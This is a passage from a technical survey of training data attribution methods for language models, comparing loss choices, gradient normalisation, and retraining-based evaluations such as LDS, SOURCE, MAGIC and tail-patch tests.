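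The log-odds loss, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, compares the correct token with all the others together. Its derivatives are $-1$ for the correct token and $p_i/(1-p)$ for the others. Multiplying these by $1-p$ gives the cross-entropy derivatives, so by the chain rule

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell_{\text{cross-entropy}}=(1-p)\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell_{\text{log-odds}}.$$

The two gradients point in the same direction, but cross-entropy shrinks a token's gradient as the model becomes more confident.

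| Probability of the correct token | Cross-entropy loss | Its derivative for the correct token | Log-odds loss | Its derivative for the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.01 | −4.6 | −1 |

When a token's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the cross-entropy derivative becomes 50 times smaller, while the log-odds derivative stays the same. Training raises the probability of the tokens that state a fact, so once the model has learned the fact, their cross-entropy gradients are almost zero and the document's score comes mainly from tokens the model still predicts poorly.

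For a classifier, the factor $1-p$ is a single number per example, so dividing the gradient by its norm removes that factor. A document's gradient is a sum over tokens, each with its own factor, so rescaling the sum cannot remove them all.

However, the factor $1-p$ correctly describes how little another training step on a well-learned token would change a model trained on cross-entropy. A log-odds score therefore loses its direct link to the training loss, and only experiments can show whether it finds the right documents more often.

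### Invented facts with known sources

Yu and colleagues built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT) by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on facts that existed nowhere else. It has two tasks:

- In Function Bindings, each fact says that a made-up function always returns the same made-up value. Another language model wrote documents of about 140 words about each function, such as tutorials and test files. The queries, such as "The output of f2(67) is", use a phrasing that the documents avoid.
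- In Rule Routings, each fact is a rule for sorting objects into two queues. For instance, a suitcase with a red strap goes to the Birch queue and any other suitcase to Cedar. The queries use new nouns and new combinations of properties.

The main experiments used 50 facts and 200 queries, and varied the number $N$ of documents per fact from 1 to 50. A second version of Function Bindings added one distractor per document. Each distractor copied the wording of the queries and ended in the correct answer, but named a different function. The measure was Recall@N, the share of a fact's $N$ documents that rank in the top $N$. Random ranking would score 0.02, or 0.01 with distractors.

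Qwen3.5 contains recurrent layers, which caused a problem that would not show up in code written for images. Batching code pads shorter texts on the left so that all texts in a batch have the same length. In some settings, the recurrent layers processed this padding as content, and the padding could then dominate the gradient and reduce the results to chance. Yu and colleagues removed the padding before computing each gradient.

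With the methods as published, repeating a fact made its sources harder to find. These are the results for Function Bindings without distractors:

| Method | $N=1$ | $N=5$ | $N=10$ | $N=30$ | $N=50$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, gradients projected to 4,000 numbers | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| TRAK, gradients projected to 126,976 numbers | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
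| Gradient dot product | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Much of TRAK's drop from about 0.9 to below 0.1 comes from its small projection, since the wider version still found half of the documents at $N=50$. Repetition also varied with $N$, because every model trained for about 1,000 steps and so saw each document 200 times at $N=1$ but only four times at $N=50$. Like near-copies, repetition weakens the link between a document stating a fact and the model depending on that document for it.

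Distractors lowered recall more. Averaged over $N$, they cut EK-FAC's recall from 0.59 to 0.06 and TRAK's to zero, while BM25 still reached 0.96. BM25 has an easy task here because each function's name is a unique search term.

### Sum, mean or top tokens

Yu and colleagues made two changes to the methods. They replaced cross-entropy with the log-odds loss when computing the gradients, and scored each document by the mean of its ten highest token scores. A small example with invented scores shows why the choice of total matters:

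| Document | Token scores | Sum | Mean | Mean of top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 tokens, states the fact | Ten at 5, the rest at 0 | 50 | 0.21 | 5 |
| 12 tokens, worded like the query | All at 1 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| 2,000 tokens, loosely related | All at 0.05 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The short text ranks first by the mean, and the long one ranks first by the sum. The document that states the fact ranks first only by the top-ten score.

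With both changes, recall averaged over all tasks rose by 35 percentage points for TrackStar, which normalises its gradients, and by 72 for the gradient dot product. These were the smallest and largest gains among the six methods that have token scores and normally use cross-entropy, a group that excludes TRAK.

Without distractors, the loss did nearly all the work on Function Bindings. Switching to log-odds raised the dot product's average recall from 0.07 to 0.99, even with the mean over all tokens. With distractors, the total mattered as well:

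| Method | Cross-entropy, mean | Cross-entropy, sum | Cross-entropy, top ten | Log-odds, mean | Log-odds, sum | Log-odds, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| EK-FAC | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| TracIn, with projected gradients | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

The distractors had about 12 tokens each and the real documents about 240, so averaging over tokens divided a real document's score by a number 20 times larger. Using the sum instead avoided most of the damage once the loss was log-odds. Selecting the top ten tokens added 14 points for the dot product and one for EK-FAC.

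Rule Routings remained difficult for EK-FAC, which improved from 0.19 to 0.55, and for the dot product, which improved from 0.04 to 0.31. BM25 found every document. In one example, cross-entropy gave the highest token scores to object names and ranked a correct document 1,499th out of 1,500. Log-odds gave the highest scores to the words that named the queue and ranked the document 12th.

TRAK already takes the gradient of the log-odds, but then multiplies each document's score by one minus the average probability of its tokens. When distractors were included, this factor was below 0.01 for the real documents, which the models had memorised, and about 0.2 for the distractors, so a distractor ranked first for every query. Dropping the factor raised TRAK's average recall from zero to 0.24. Without distractors, dropping it changed almost nothing, and recall at $N=50$ stayed at 0.07.

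TracIn's results suggest that memorisation at the end of training is only part of the explanation. TracIn includes early checkpoints, when the model was less sure of the facts. At $N=50$, TracIn with cross-entropy found 22% of the documents, twice as many as the dot product at the final checkpoint, but switching to log-odds raised this to 100%. One possible reason is that each document repeats its answer several times, so the later mentions are easy to predict from the earlier ones even before the model has learned the fact.

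Top-ten scores leave out a document's negative terms, so they cannot identify text that worked against the answer. They also no longer add up to an estimate of what removing the document would do. A very long document has more chances to contain ten high scores by luck. The benchmark did not test this because its longest documents had fewer than 300 tokens.

### Removing the top-ranked documents

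The benchmark measures whether a method finds the documents that state a fact. To test whether the documents affected the model, Yu and colleagues used FTRACE-TREX, a set of encyclopedia sentences annotated with the facts they state. They fine-tuned mT5-small on 1.56 million examples made from these sentences and chose 50 facts that the model learned during fine-tuning. For each method, they removed the 11,522 examples the method ranked highest for these facts, then retrained the model with eight random seeds. The table gives the drop in accuracy on the 50 facts, in percentage points, compared with retraining on all the data.

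| Method | As published | Log-odds, all tokens | Log-odds, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 8 | 40 | No token scores |
| EK-FAC | 30 | 44 | 46 |
| Gradient dot product | 7 | 22 | 23 |

The log-odds loss improved all three methods by well over the standard errors of two to four points. Selecting the top ten tokens made little difference. Removing the examples BM25 retrieved lowered accuracy by 15 points, although these included 76% of the annotated examples.

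Two details weaken the gains somewhat. The test ran TRAK on one model instead of the usual ensemble of ten, which may partly explain its weak starting point. The text selected for removal by the log-odds rankings also included more that taught a general pattern of answers. Accuracy on other facts of the same kind, such as other people's birthplaces, fell by 12 points with TRAK's log-odds ranking and by 4 with its published one.

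Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, found evidence against using log-odds. They used TRAK with an 8-billion-parameter model to rank 19.6 million encyclopedia sentences for each fact they traced. They measured the mean reciprocal rank, which is one divided by the rank of the first sentence that states the fact, averaged over facts. It was 0.122 when they multiplied each token's gradient by $1-p$, which restores the cross-entropy gradient. It fell to 0.001 when they multiplied each document's gradient by an average factor instead, as TRAK normally does. That factor varied only between 0.6 and 1.0, so it had little effect and the ranking was essentially by log-odds.

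The difference may come from memorisation. Yu and colleagues trained on each document in the benchmark at least four times, and the tokens that stated the fact became highly predictable. Chang and colleagues trained their model on web text and scored sentences it may not have seen. The tokens it predicted confidently may mostly have been easy ones, such as the second half of a common word, and log-odds gives these full weight. If so, log-odds is a good choice after fine-tuning for several epochs but risky for pretraining data.

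CATT does not settle the question, because it covers only fine-tuning on a single task. That fine-tuning was heavy enough to lower the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, from 49.5% to between 20% and 34%. All its answers are single tokens, so it does not show how to combine the tokens of a longer answer. The choice of ten tokens came from a benchmark with known sources. Rule Routings worked better with more than ten, and an ordinary corpus has no ground truth for choosing the number.

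### Normalising gradients

Training examples with large gradients can fill the top ranks for any query, as they did with image classifiers, LSTMs and BERT. With text, document length is another cause, because the size of a document's gradient depends on its number of tokens.

Suppose every token's gradient has length 1 and the gradients are perpendicular to each other. The gradient of the summed loss over $T$ tokens then has length $\sqrt T$, and the gradient of the mean loss has length $1/\sqrt T$. For a 12-token text, these lengths are 3.5 and 0.29. For a 240-token text, they are 15.5 and 0.065. Summing therefore favours the longer text by a factor of 4.5, and averaging favours the shorter one by the same factor.

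Both biases appear in practice. Chang and colleagues summed over tokens, and without normalisation they often retrieved long, irrelevant passages. Xia and colleagues averaged, and their scores heavily favoured short answers, which made the selected training data markedly worse. *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation* (2025) reports a consistent negative correlation between gradient length and the number of answer tokens. According to *In Good GRACEs* (2025), the length of the averaged gradient falls roughly as $1/\log T$. It therefore shrinks threefold from 10 to 1,000 tokens, whereas it would shrink tenfold if the tokens' gradients were perpendicular, so they probably point partly in the same direction.

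*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) shows how this bias can mislead. It scores each fine-tuning example by how much it weakens a model's safety training. Without normalisation, the 1,000 highest-scoring examples had answers averaging only 12 tokens. But short answers were not dangerous in themselves. When the examples were instead grouped by length, training on the shortest answers, which averaged three tokens, led to the lowest rate of successful attacks.

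The usual remedy is gradient cosine, also called unit normalisation, which divides the training gradient $g_z$ and the query gradient $g_q$ by their lengths. Only dividing by the length of $g_z$ changes the ranking, because the length of $g_q$ is the same for every document. The sum and the mean of the token gradients give the same cosine, since they differ by the factor $T$.

In tests by Chang and colleagues, unit normalisation raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.064 to 0.266 on encyclopedia sentences, and from 0.003 to 0.252 on 365 million web passages, which vary more in length (up to 2,048 tokens). One training step on a top-ranked sentence also raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.65 percentage points on average, compared with 0.35 without normalisation. This is surprising, because a text with a large gradient should change the model more. Chang and colleagues conclude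 that normalisation mainly removes noise.

When the score includes an inverse curvature matrix $B$, the gradient's length can be computed with $B$ too. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traced grammatical knowledge to training sentences with a form of relative influence, $g_q^\top Bg_z/\sqrt{g_z^\top Bg_z}$. Hammoudeh and Lowd recommend dividing by the ordinary length instead, which is faster because it requires no further products with the curvature matrix.

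Normalisation can in turn favour very short texts. Suppose a passage contributes 5 units of gradient in the query's direction, and every other token in the document adds 1 unit in its own unrelated direction. With 10 other tokens, the cosine is $5/\sqrt{25+10}=0.85$. With 240, it is $5/\sqrt{25+240}=0.31$, although the passage is the same. A one-line statement of a fact will therefore outrank a long article that contains the same line.

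The same effect appears with the benchmark's distractors. With log-odds gradients over all tokens, average recall was 0.85 for the sum, 0.44 for the cosine and 0.05 for the mean. In the perpendicular case, the cosine divides the sum by $\sqrt T$ and the mean divides it by $T$, so recall fell as the penalty on length grew. TrackStar, which normalises by the whole document's gradient, reached only 0.13 with distractors even when it used the top ten tokens. Yu and colleagues suspect, but did not check, that its normalisation favours short documents.

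The change of loss is still needed with unit normalisation. On Function Bindings without distractors, gradient cosine had an average recall of 0.08 with cross-entropy and 0.99 with log-odds. A quick check for a new corpus is to compare the lengths of the top-ranked documents with those of the whole corpus. If nearly all the top-ranked documents are very long or very short whatever the query, the scaling probably determines the ranking.

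## Testing scores by retraining, on images and on text

Finding the documents that state a fact does not show what the model would have done without them. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) comes closer to testing this, because it compares a method's predicted outputs with those of retrained models. Researchers have used it on both images and text to evaluate TRAK, EK-FAC influence functions, and two methods that follow the training run, SOURCE and MAGIC.

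### LDS results on CIFAR-10 and text

The TRAK results in this table come from Park and colleagues. The EK-FAC and SOURCE results come from *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, which introduced SOURCE. The MAGIC results come from *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026). For EK-FAC and SOURCE, the last column gives each method's rank among the methods tested on a single trained model.

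| Method | Data and model | Share of data kept | Retrained models | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 50% | 500 | 0.27 |
| TRAK | QNLI question-answer pairs, BERT | 50% | 500 | 0.42 |
| EK-FAC | CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 50% | 2,000 | Below SOURCE |
| EK-FAC | WikiText-2 encyclopedia text, GPT-2 | 50% | 500 | Below SOURCE |
| SOURCE | CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 50% | 2,000 | Highest of five methods |
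| SOURCE | WikiText-2, GPT-2 | 50% | 500 | Highest of four methods |
| MAGIC | CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 99% | 300 | 0.91 |
| MAGIC | CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 95% | 300 | 0.78 |
| MAGIC | TinyStories, a GPT-2-style model | 99% | 300 | 0.995 |
| MAGIC | TinyStories, a GPT-2-style model | 95% | 300 | 0.996 |

MAGIC's 0.91 and TRAK's 0.27 are not comparable. TRAK's test removed half the data, a far larger change than the 1% removed in MAGIC's. MAGIC's score on CIFAR-10 fell by 0.13 when Chen and colleagues removed 5% instead of 1%. They also kept the random seed fixed, whereas the other tests averaged several runs with different seeds.

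The higher scores on text don't mean that text is easier to attribute. The image networks started from random weights, while every text model in the table started from a pretrained one. The text scores cover only the fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on just 2,048 chunks of 512 tokens, and each query was the single token after a held-out chunk. This short run may change the model so little that a linear approximation is nearly exact. Park and colleagues averaged TRAK over 20 models for CIFAR-10 and 10 models for QNLI. They also removed a layer that made BERT's outputs saturate, which raised the LDS.

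Comparing methods within one set of experiments is safer. Park and colleagues ran the same test on four methods:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | QNLI |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.271 | 0.416 |
| Datamodels, from 5,000 and 20,000 trained models | 0.199 | 0.344 |
| TracIn | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| Influence function, last layer only | 0.037 | 0.114 |

The top two methods rank in the same order on text as on images. The bottom two swap places, but their margins of error overlap on both datasets. The influence function tested was also a weak version, because its solver diverged or ran out of memory with more layers.

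Influence functions do much better when EK-FAC covers nearly the whole network. On FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, averaging over ten trained models instead of using one raised the LDS from 0.46 to 0.53 for SOURCE, from 0.30 to 0.45 for EK-FAC, from 0.20 to 0.21 for TracIn and from 0.08 to 0.26 for TRAK. TRAK therefore depends heavily on having several models, which is a serious drawback for anyone with only one large language model.

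Averaging over models helped on both images and text. SOURCE beat EK-FAC on both kinds of data when each method used a single model. With ten models, SOURCE had the highest LDS on every dataset except CIFAR-10.

*MAGIC* reports a larger gap between methods. When 1% of the data was removed, MAGIC's predictions on CIFAR-10 had a correlation of 0.96 with the losses of the retrained models, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. On Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC reached 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than chance. The fixed seed partly explains the gap, because TRAK and EK-FAC are designed to predict the average over many runs.

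### Noise from random seeds

Suppose $f$ is the output of a model retrained on some subset, and $\hat f$ is a method's prediction. Over random seeds, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb E\big[(\hat f-f)^2\big]=\big(\hat f-\mathbb E[f]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(f).$$

A better method can shrink only the first term. The second is the variation between runs on the same data, and it limits the LDS that any method can reach. Let the choice of subset contribute a variance of $s^2$ to the outputs and the seed a variance of $v$. If researchers average $R$ runs per subset, even a perfect prediction of the average has a correlation of only

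$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{s^2+v/R}}.$$

If the seed contributes four times as much variance as the data, this limit is 0.45 for one run, 0.75 for five and 0.91 for 20. The SOURCE experiments used 20 runs per subset on CIFAR-10 and five on text, so the same method could score lower on text for this reason alone. In those experiments, the LDS rose with the number of runs.

Noise from retraining matters most when only one example is removed. In the SOURCE experiments, every method's LDS on neural networks dropped sharply in this case. But influence functions still predicted the effect of removing one point well on linear models solved to the exact optimum, where seeds make no difference. This suggests that much of the drop on neural networks comes from this noise.

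MAGIC avoids the noise by fixing the initialization and the order of the data, so it predicts how one particular model would have differed without certain examples. The distributional attribution of Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead predicts how the distribution of results across training runs would change. Suppose a query's loss is 1.9 or 2.1, equally often, when a certain example is in the training data, and 1 or 3, equally often, when it is left out. The average loss is 2 either way, so the average leave-one-out effect is zero. The example still counts as influential under distributional attribution, because removing it widens the spread of losses.

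Mlodozeniec and colleagues also derive influence functions as a limit of differentiating through training, without assuming a convex loss. Their derivation is a reason to expect influence functions to be informative about neural networks, where the usual derivation doesn't apply.

Which of the two approaches is better depends on the purpose. To investigate an error in a deployed model, one needs the effects for that particular model. An average over seeds is more useful when deciding whether to license a dataset for a future model, because leave-one-out effects from one run may be a poor guide to those in the next. Repeating a fixed-seed calculation on several runs can also provide this average.

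### Unfinished, single-pass and staged training

The CIFAR-10 networks in these tests went through their data about 25 times. Language model training usually stops well before the loss reaches a minimum, often uses each text only once, and has separate stages such as pretraining and fine-tuning. The timing of a text in training can therefore matter as much as its content.

In gradient descent along one direction with curvature $\sigma$ and learning rate $\eta$, each later step multiplies the change that an example made by $1-\eta\sigma$. If $\eta\sigma=0.01$, a thousand later steps shrink the change to 0.004% of its size. If $\eta\sigma=0.0001$, about 90% of it remains. Text from early in a single pass may therefore have lost its effect along directions of high curvature, while the effect of text from the last step is intact. An influence function gives both texts the same score if their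 gradients are equal at the end of training.

When the parameters $\hat\theta$ are not at a minimum, the damped formula still approximates the proximal Bregman response function of Bae and colleagues, which solves this problem:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_iD\big(f(x_i,\theta),f(x_i,\hat\theta)\big)-\frac1nL(z,\theta)+\frac\lambda2\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2.$$

Here $D$ measures how far the predictions on example $i$ have moved from the current model's, and is zero when they haven't moved. The middle term raises the loss on $z$. Without it, the current parameters are already a minimum, whether or not training had converged, because the other two terms are zero there. Adding the middle term and solving to first order gives the shift

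$$\Delta\approx\frac1n(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta),$$

where $G$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix. This is the usual influence estimate with damping.

The calculation therefore makes the finished model worse on $z$ while changing its other predictions as little as possible, rather than recreating a training run without $z$. Two-stage training creates another problem, because the formula needs one combined dataset and assumes that the final parameters fit all of it well. Fine-tuning may have erased part of what the model learned in the first stage.

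### Following the run in segments

SOURCE approximates the effect of removing an example from the run itself. It divides training into a few segments and treats the gradient and curvature as constant within each:

1. Save several checkpoints in each segment, and average the example's gradient $g$ and the curvature $H$ over them.
2. Estimate the part of the example's effect that remains at the end of the segment. After $K$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, it is $\frac1n(I-e^{-\eta KH})H^{-1}g$.
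3. Multiply this by $e^{-\eta KH}$ for each later segment, using that segment's own values, to account for what later training erased.
4. Add up the segments and multiply by the query's gradient.

EK-FAC makes the matrix exponentials practical, because it supplies the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the curvature. In a direction with curvature $\sigma$, step 2 multiplies the gradient by $(1-e^{-\eta K\sigma})/\sigma$. For $\eta=0.1$ and $K=100$, this can be compared with an influence function, without damping and with a damping of $1/(\eta K)=0.1$:

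| Curvature | SOURCE, one segment | Damped influence function | Undamped influence function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 6.3 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 100 |

The undamped formula overstates the effect in the flattest direction, as it does for the vanished paths in recurrent networks. Here the overstatement is about tenfold, and damping matched to the length of the training run nearly corrects it. SOURCE with one segment is therefore close to an influence function whose damping follows from the training settings.

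The separate segments matter for staged training. Fine-tuning with $\eta K=10$ leaves about 0.005% of a pretraining example's effect in a direction with curvature 1, but 90% in a direction with curvature 0.01. Within a segment, however, SOURCE averages over the places where the example could have appeared instead of using its exact position, which loses information when the model sees each text once.

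The published experiments used six checkpoints and three segments for most tasks. Since SOURCE repeats the EK-FAC calculation at every checkpoint, it took six times as much computation as an ordinary EK-FAC influence function. A faster version averages the parameters within each segment, which reduces this to three times. On FashionMNIST, this version had an LDS of 0.42, between those of full SOURCE and EK-FAC.

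*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* tested attribution on models whose training was unfinished. They were trained for three epochs on concrete-strength measurements or FashionMNIST, with 30% of the targets or labels corrupted. TracIn beat influence functions, reversing their usual order, and SOURCE beat both. The paper also tested staged training, using rotated digits and pictures in different artistic styles, and attributed the final model's behaviour to data from the first stage. SOURCE with a single model typically beat its competitors even when they averaged over ten models.

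These conditions most resemble language-model training, but the experiments tested them only on images and tables. The text tests used BERT and GPT-2 fine-tuned in a single stage. They still show that SOURCE works on text. In a different kind of test on RTE, a small inference dataset, removing the examples that SOURCE ranked highest changed more of BERT's correct answers to wrong ones than removing the other methods' top examples.

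### Differentiating through the whole run

MAGIC gets its exact influence scores by going back through the finished run with an algorithm called REPLAY:

1. Take the derivative of the query's loss with respect to the final state of training, which includes the optimiser's running averages.
2. Restore the state and batch of the last step.
3. Record how the weight of each example in that batch would have affected the query through that step.
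4. Convert the derivative into one with respect to the state before the step, then repeat for the previous step.
5. Add up the recorded effects for each example.

REPLAY uses the actual batches in order, so MAGIC accounts for when each example appeared and everything the model learned afterwards. The remaining error comes from treating the effect of removal as linear in the data weights, and it grows as more data is removed.

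In practice, one MAGIC query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. A single CIFAR-10 query takes about 15 minutes on a data-centre GPU, and TRAK and EK-FAC take 20 to 100 times longer. But MAGIC repeats the work for every query, whereas TRAK and EK-FAC do most of theirs only once.

The training procedure must also be smooth, so that a small change in the data weights changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard procedures aren't smooth in this sense. *MAGIC* suggests training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point, but the scores then leave out the effect of the data used in those steps. *MAGIC* may have used models and settings chosen to suit the method, so the method may not reach a correlation above 0.9 on an unusual recurrent network.

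Chen and colleagues reduce the work when there are many queries. Differentiation is linear, so one REPLAY pass on a weighted sum of query losses returns the same weighted sum of their scores. Their method SPELL runs a limited number of passes on chosen combinations, then estimates each query's scores from the results. They compared it with simpler ways of using 50 passes for 500 queries, after removing 1% of the data:

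| Method | CIFAR-10 | TinyStories |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, 500 passes | 0.909 | 0.995 |
| SPELL | 0.335 | 0.393 |
| Random combinations | 0.246 | 0.319 |
| MAGE, designed to recover the table of scores | 0.236 | 0.298 |
| Only 50 of the queries | 0.223 | 0.268 |
| Main directions of the query gradients | 0.154 | 0.228 |

The methods rank in the same order on images and text, and SPELL keeps a similar share of MAGIC's score on each, 37% and 39%. Because both were scored with the same test, this is some of the better evidence that rankings carry over, though the methods compared are closely related. The savings also come with a large loss in score. Even with 100 passes, SPELL reached only about half of MAGIC's score.

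MAGE came closest to recovering the table of scores for all queries, but it predicted retraining less well than SPELL. Error in the table depends mostly on queries with very large scores, while the LDS counts every query equally. An approximation with lower total error can therefore be worse at predicting retraining.

### Further training from the final model

People who download a model often have neither its checkpoints nor the means to retrain it. For this case, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, propose a different standard. They continue training from the final parameters, once with an example and once without it, and compare the results:

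$$a_i=\mathbb E\big[L(q,\theta_{\text{further},-i})-L(q,\theta_{\text{further}})\big].$$

The subtraction matters because an unfinished model changes with further training even if no data is removed. The average is over random orderings of the data.

This test covered four tabular datasets, CIFAR-10 and SST-2 film reviews, with up to 100 left-out examples per dataset and 100 random seeds. Gradient dot products agreed well with the retraining results at first, but less well as further training continued. Influence functions were steadier but never matched the dot products' best agreement. This fits the theory, since a dot product describes one small training step, and curvature only starts to matter over many steps.

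Agreement was much lower for all methods on CIFAR-10 (images) and SST-2 (text) than on tabular data, and Wei and colleagues concede that the scores may not resemble further training at all on these two datasets. A method that works on a small tabular dataset may therefore fail on a ResNet as well as on BERT. Averaging the measured effects over seeds brought them closer to the scores on every dataset, and most of the improvement came from the first 10 or 20 seeds.

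The results don't contradict the higher LDS of influence functions elsewhere. Continuing to train a finished model without an example cannot undo what the model learned from it earlier. It measures how sensitive the finished model is to the example, which is closer to what influence functions estimate in Bae and colleagues' account than to the effect of retraining from scratch.

### How the optimiser and learning rate affect accuracy

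Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, looked for the sources of error in attribution methods that follow the training run. They removed an example from one update, ran the rest of training on the same batches, and measured the change in loss. If training uses each text only once, this is the same as removing the text from the training data.

Their main suspect was the optimiser. SGD-influence, which RNNRepair's comparison also included, assumes plain gradient descent, while most language models train with AdamW, a version of Adam. The correction is not simple, because AdamW carries the effect of an example forward in its running averages and divides each update by a quantity that itself depends on the gradient. The new method, AdamW-influence, follows the parameters and both running averages together. The table gives the rank correlation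 with the measured effects at the highest and lowest learning rates:

| Model and data | Learning rate | SGD-influence | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
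| Llama 3.2 1B, Alpaca instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Matching the optimiser and lowering the learning rate each helped on every model. The learning rate often mattered more than the type of data. Lowering it raised the correlation on the convolutional network from 0.090 to 0.791. The two text models also differ from each other more than GPT-2 differs from the image networks at their best settings.

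This happens because the method uses a linear approximation of each update. A higher learning rate makes each approximation worse, and the errors accumulate over the remaining steps. On MNIST, AdamW-influence ranked examples from the last few steps almost perfectly, even at the highest learning rate, but did worse on earlier ones. In a long single-pass run, scores may therefore be much less reliable for text seen early than for text seen near the end.

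Deng and colleagues also derive a way to estimate the error for each example without retraining. The estimate had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true error, but they tested it only on MNIST. For choosing training data, looking a few steps ahead matched or beat using scores from a complete run in all four tasks they tried, two of them with Llama. The best number of steps on MNIST rose from 5 to 25 as the learning rate fell from 0.01 to 0.0001.

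### A negative result on large language models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their experiments. They fine-tuned language models and checked whether the scores could pick out harmful training examples, examples of the same class as the query, and examples that contained a hidden trigger. Comparing the model's internal representations worked better. They propose three causes:

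- The approximations needed to invert the curvature of such a large model introduce too much error.
- It's unclear whether fine-tuning has converged, as the formula requires.
- A change in the parameters does not necessarily correspond to a change in the model's behaviour, so the definition itself may be at fault.

The Gemma-2B experiment supports the first two causes. MAGIC, which needs neither an approximate inverse nor convergence, predicted the effect of removing data almost perfectly, while TRAK and EK-FAC failed on the same test. The effect was therefore predictable, but the approximations missed it. The experiment can't separate the two causes because MAGIC avoids both.

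The third cause is harder to judge. An influence function multiplies the parameters' movement by the query's gradient, so a large movement that leaves the query's loss unchanged gets a score near zero. But a small change in loss need not change what the model writes, and an LDS computed from losses would not show whether it does. MAGIC's success therefore removes the objection for loss, but not for behaviour such as refusing a request.

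Detection and retraining tests also measure different things. A harmful example may closely resemble the query and still have little effect if the model trained on hundreds like it, so poor detection doesn't by itself show that a score mispredicts the results of retraining. Better loss functions can also help. After the switch to log-odds, removing EK-FAC's top examples from FTRACE-TREX did far more damage than removing BM25's.

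The negative result is good evidence against trusting a standard influence function on a large language model without a check, but weak evidence against gradient-based attribution in general. The positive results come from fine-tuning models of at most about two billion parameters, and they do not show that any method can predict the effect of removing a document from pretraining.

### Proxy models and the tail-patch test

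If a model is too large to retrain, researchers can run the LDS test on a small proxy with the same architecture, data format and attribution code. The TinyStories test is about the right size, with 2,048 training examples and 300 retrained models for each removal fraction. A proxy can expose programming errors, because a bug in the attribution code will make its predictions fail to match the retrained models. One such bug is starting every chunk of an LSTM from a zero state when training did not.

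The proxy should also copy the optimiser, the number of passes over the data, and the stages of training. Training for three epochs instead of twenty put TracIn ahead of influence functions on FashionMNIST, so a proxy trained for longer than the real model could favour the wrong method. The learning rate may need adjusting, because the best value usually changes with model size. Even a well-matched proxy tests the method rather than the larger model's individual scores, because the larger model may have learned from different documents.

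The tail-patch test, which Chang and colleagues used for fact tracing, works on the large model itself. Starting from the final parameters, it takes one training step on a text that the attribution method ranked highly and measures how much the probability of the query's answer rises. Then it restores the parameters and repeats this for the next text. The average rise is the method's score. *LoRIF* reports that the test's results tracked the LDS on GPT-2, where both could feasibly be computed. This supports using the test to compare methods on larger models, although agreement on one small model may not hold at a different scale or after a different kind of training.

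The two tests may also disagree in some cases, because the tail-patch test could favour gradient dot products over methods that predict retraining more accurately. By the same approximation as in TracIn, one small step of plain gradient descent raises the answer's log-probability in proportion to the gradient dot product at the final checkpoint. The tail-patch test is also a one-step version of further training, the setting in which Wei and colleagues found that dot products did best.

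It also gives little credit to a document the model has memorised, because the document's gradient is then close to zero, even if the model could not state a fact without having trained on that document. A new text that states the same fact in unfamiliar words could do better on the test, even though it was never in the training data.

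## Testing whether scores find the text that taught a fact or a rule

With text, one can check attribution scores without retraining by reading the top-ranked documents to see whether they state the fact, or show the grammar, that the query depends on. For example, when a language model completes "Carleton College is located in the following country:" with "USA", a reader can check whether a top-ranked training sentence supports that answer. Photographs don't state facts, so with CIFAR-10 a reader can check little more than whether a top-ranked image has the right label or looks like the query.

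A document can support an answer without having caused it:

- Hundreds of other documents may state the same fact, so that removing one changes nothing.
- The model may have learned the fact from earlier text, which left the document little to teach.
- The model may have guessed, for instance by inferring a person's nationality from their name.

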